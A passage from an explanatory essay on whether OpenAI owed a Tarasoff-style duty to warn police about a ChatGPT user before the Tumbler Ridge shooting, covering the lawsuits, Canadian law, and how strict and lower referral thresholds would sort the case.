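The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he killed her about two months later. Nobody had warned her or her family. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. California later passed a law limiting therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated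 a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have their own rules, and some allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the victims in Tumbler Ridge, argued in October 2026 that a similar duty applied to OpenAI. According to Infobae, OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI is probably right about the California law, which covers only psychotherapists. The requirement of an identifiable victim would also help OpenAI, which says that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Mother Jones reported that she discussed schools with ChatGPT as possible targets, but this may not be enough to identify a victim.

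A court could still extend the reasoning in *Tarasoff* to a company that talks to a user every day and has trained staff to assess threats. But a therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them well, while a chatbot company has millions of users and knows most of them only through text. A duty that is reasonable for the therapist could require the company to monitor all its users.

Besides therapists' duties, the plaintiffs can rely on their claim that ChatGPT helped the attacker, because someone who contributes to a danger can owe a duty that a bystander doesn't. OpenAI answers that the First Amendment protects conversations with its chatbot. It has also asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley set a hearing on that request for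 17 December. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Moving the cases to Canada wouldn't necessarily make the duty any clearer. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that the country has a gap in its rules on what AI companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. The OpenAI privacy policy that applied in Canada in June 2025 allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public but didn't require it to, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have advised against a referral, but they would have had trouble arguing that the policy prohibited one.

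### How two thresholds sort the same case

OpenAI's old threshold for referring users to the police required a credible and imminent risk. A strict reviewer might have wanted to know whom the user would attack, how and when. A lower threshold would still require a credible threat but let staff refer it without those details.

| Question | What is public about the June 2025 account | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
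|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threat credible? | Some reviewers thought so | Must be yes | Must be yes |
| Is there a known target? | OpenAI says she never mentioned the school | Must be yes | Helpful |
| Does the user have the means? | Unknown | Must be yes | Helpful |
| Is an attack about to happen? | No date has been reported | Must be yes | Helpful |
| Result | | Don't refer | Refer, if the reviewers were right |

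The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI's leaders may have been right that it wasn't imminent in June. If so, they applied the rule correctly, and the problem was the rule itself. It excluded anyone whose plans were still at an early stage, even though police and doctors may have the most time to help those people.

The word "imminent" can also mean that an attack might happen at any moment. Some employees who read the messages saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", according to The Next Web (2026), while leaders applied what a spokesperson called a "higher threshold". OpenAI kept the word after the shooting, and *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The new criteria therefore seem to change what staff accept as evidence of an imminent risk, and future cases will depend on how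 staff interpret the word.

Under the lower threshold, police would probably have visited the Texas teenager as well. He hasn't attacked anyone, as far as OpenAI's employees know, so the visit might have frightened his family needlessly. It might also have got him help he needed.

Whether extra referrals are justified depends partly on how often a warning prevents an attack. In the invented example above, OpenAI reports 18 future attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. If the police stop half of those attacks, they make about 1,100 needless visits for each attack prevented, which many people would accept. If they stop only one in 20, they make about 11,000 needless visits for each, and the lawyers' position looks much better.

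OpenAI could start to find out by asking the police what happened after each referral. At 15 to 30 cases a year, the company would need a long time to learn how many attacks the warnings prevented, but it would soon know how often officers found a weapon, a plan or a frightened teenager who had been writing a story. Its lawyers and investigators would then have some evidence of what a police visit does when they argue about the threshold for reporting.
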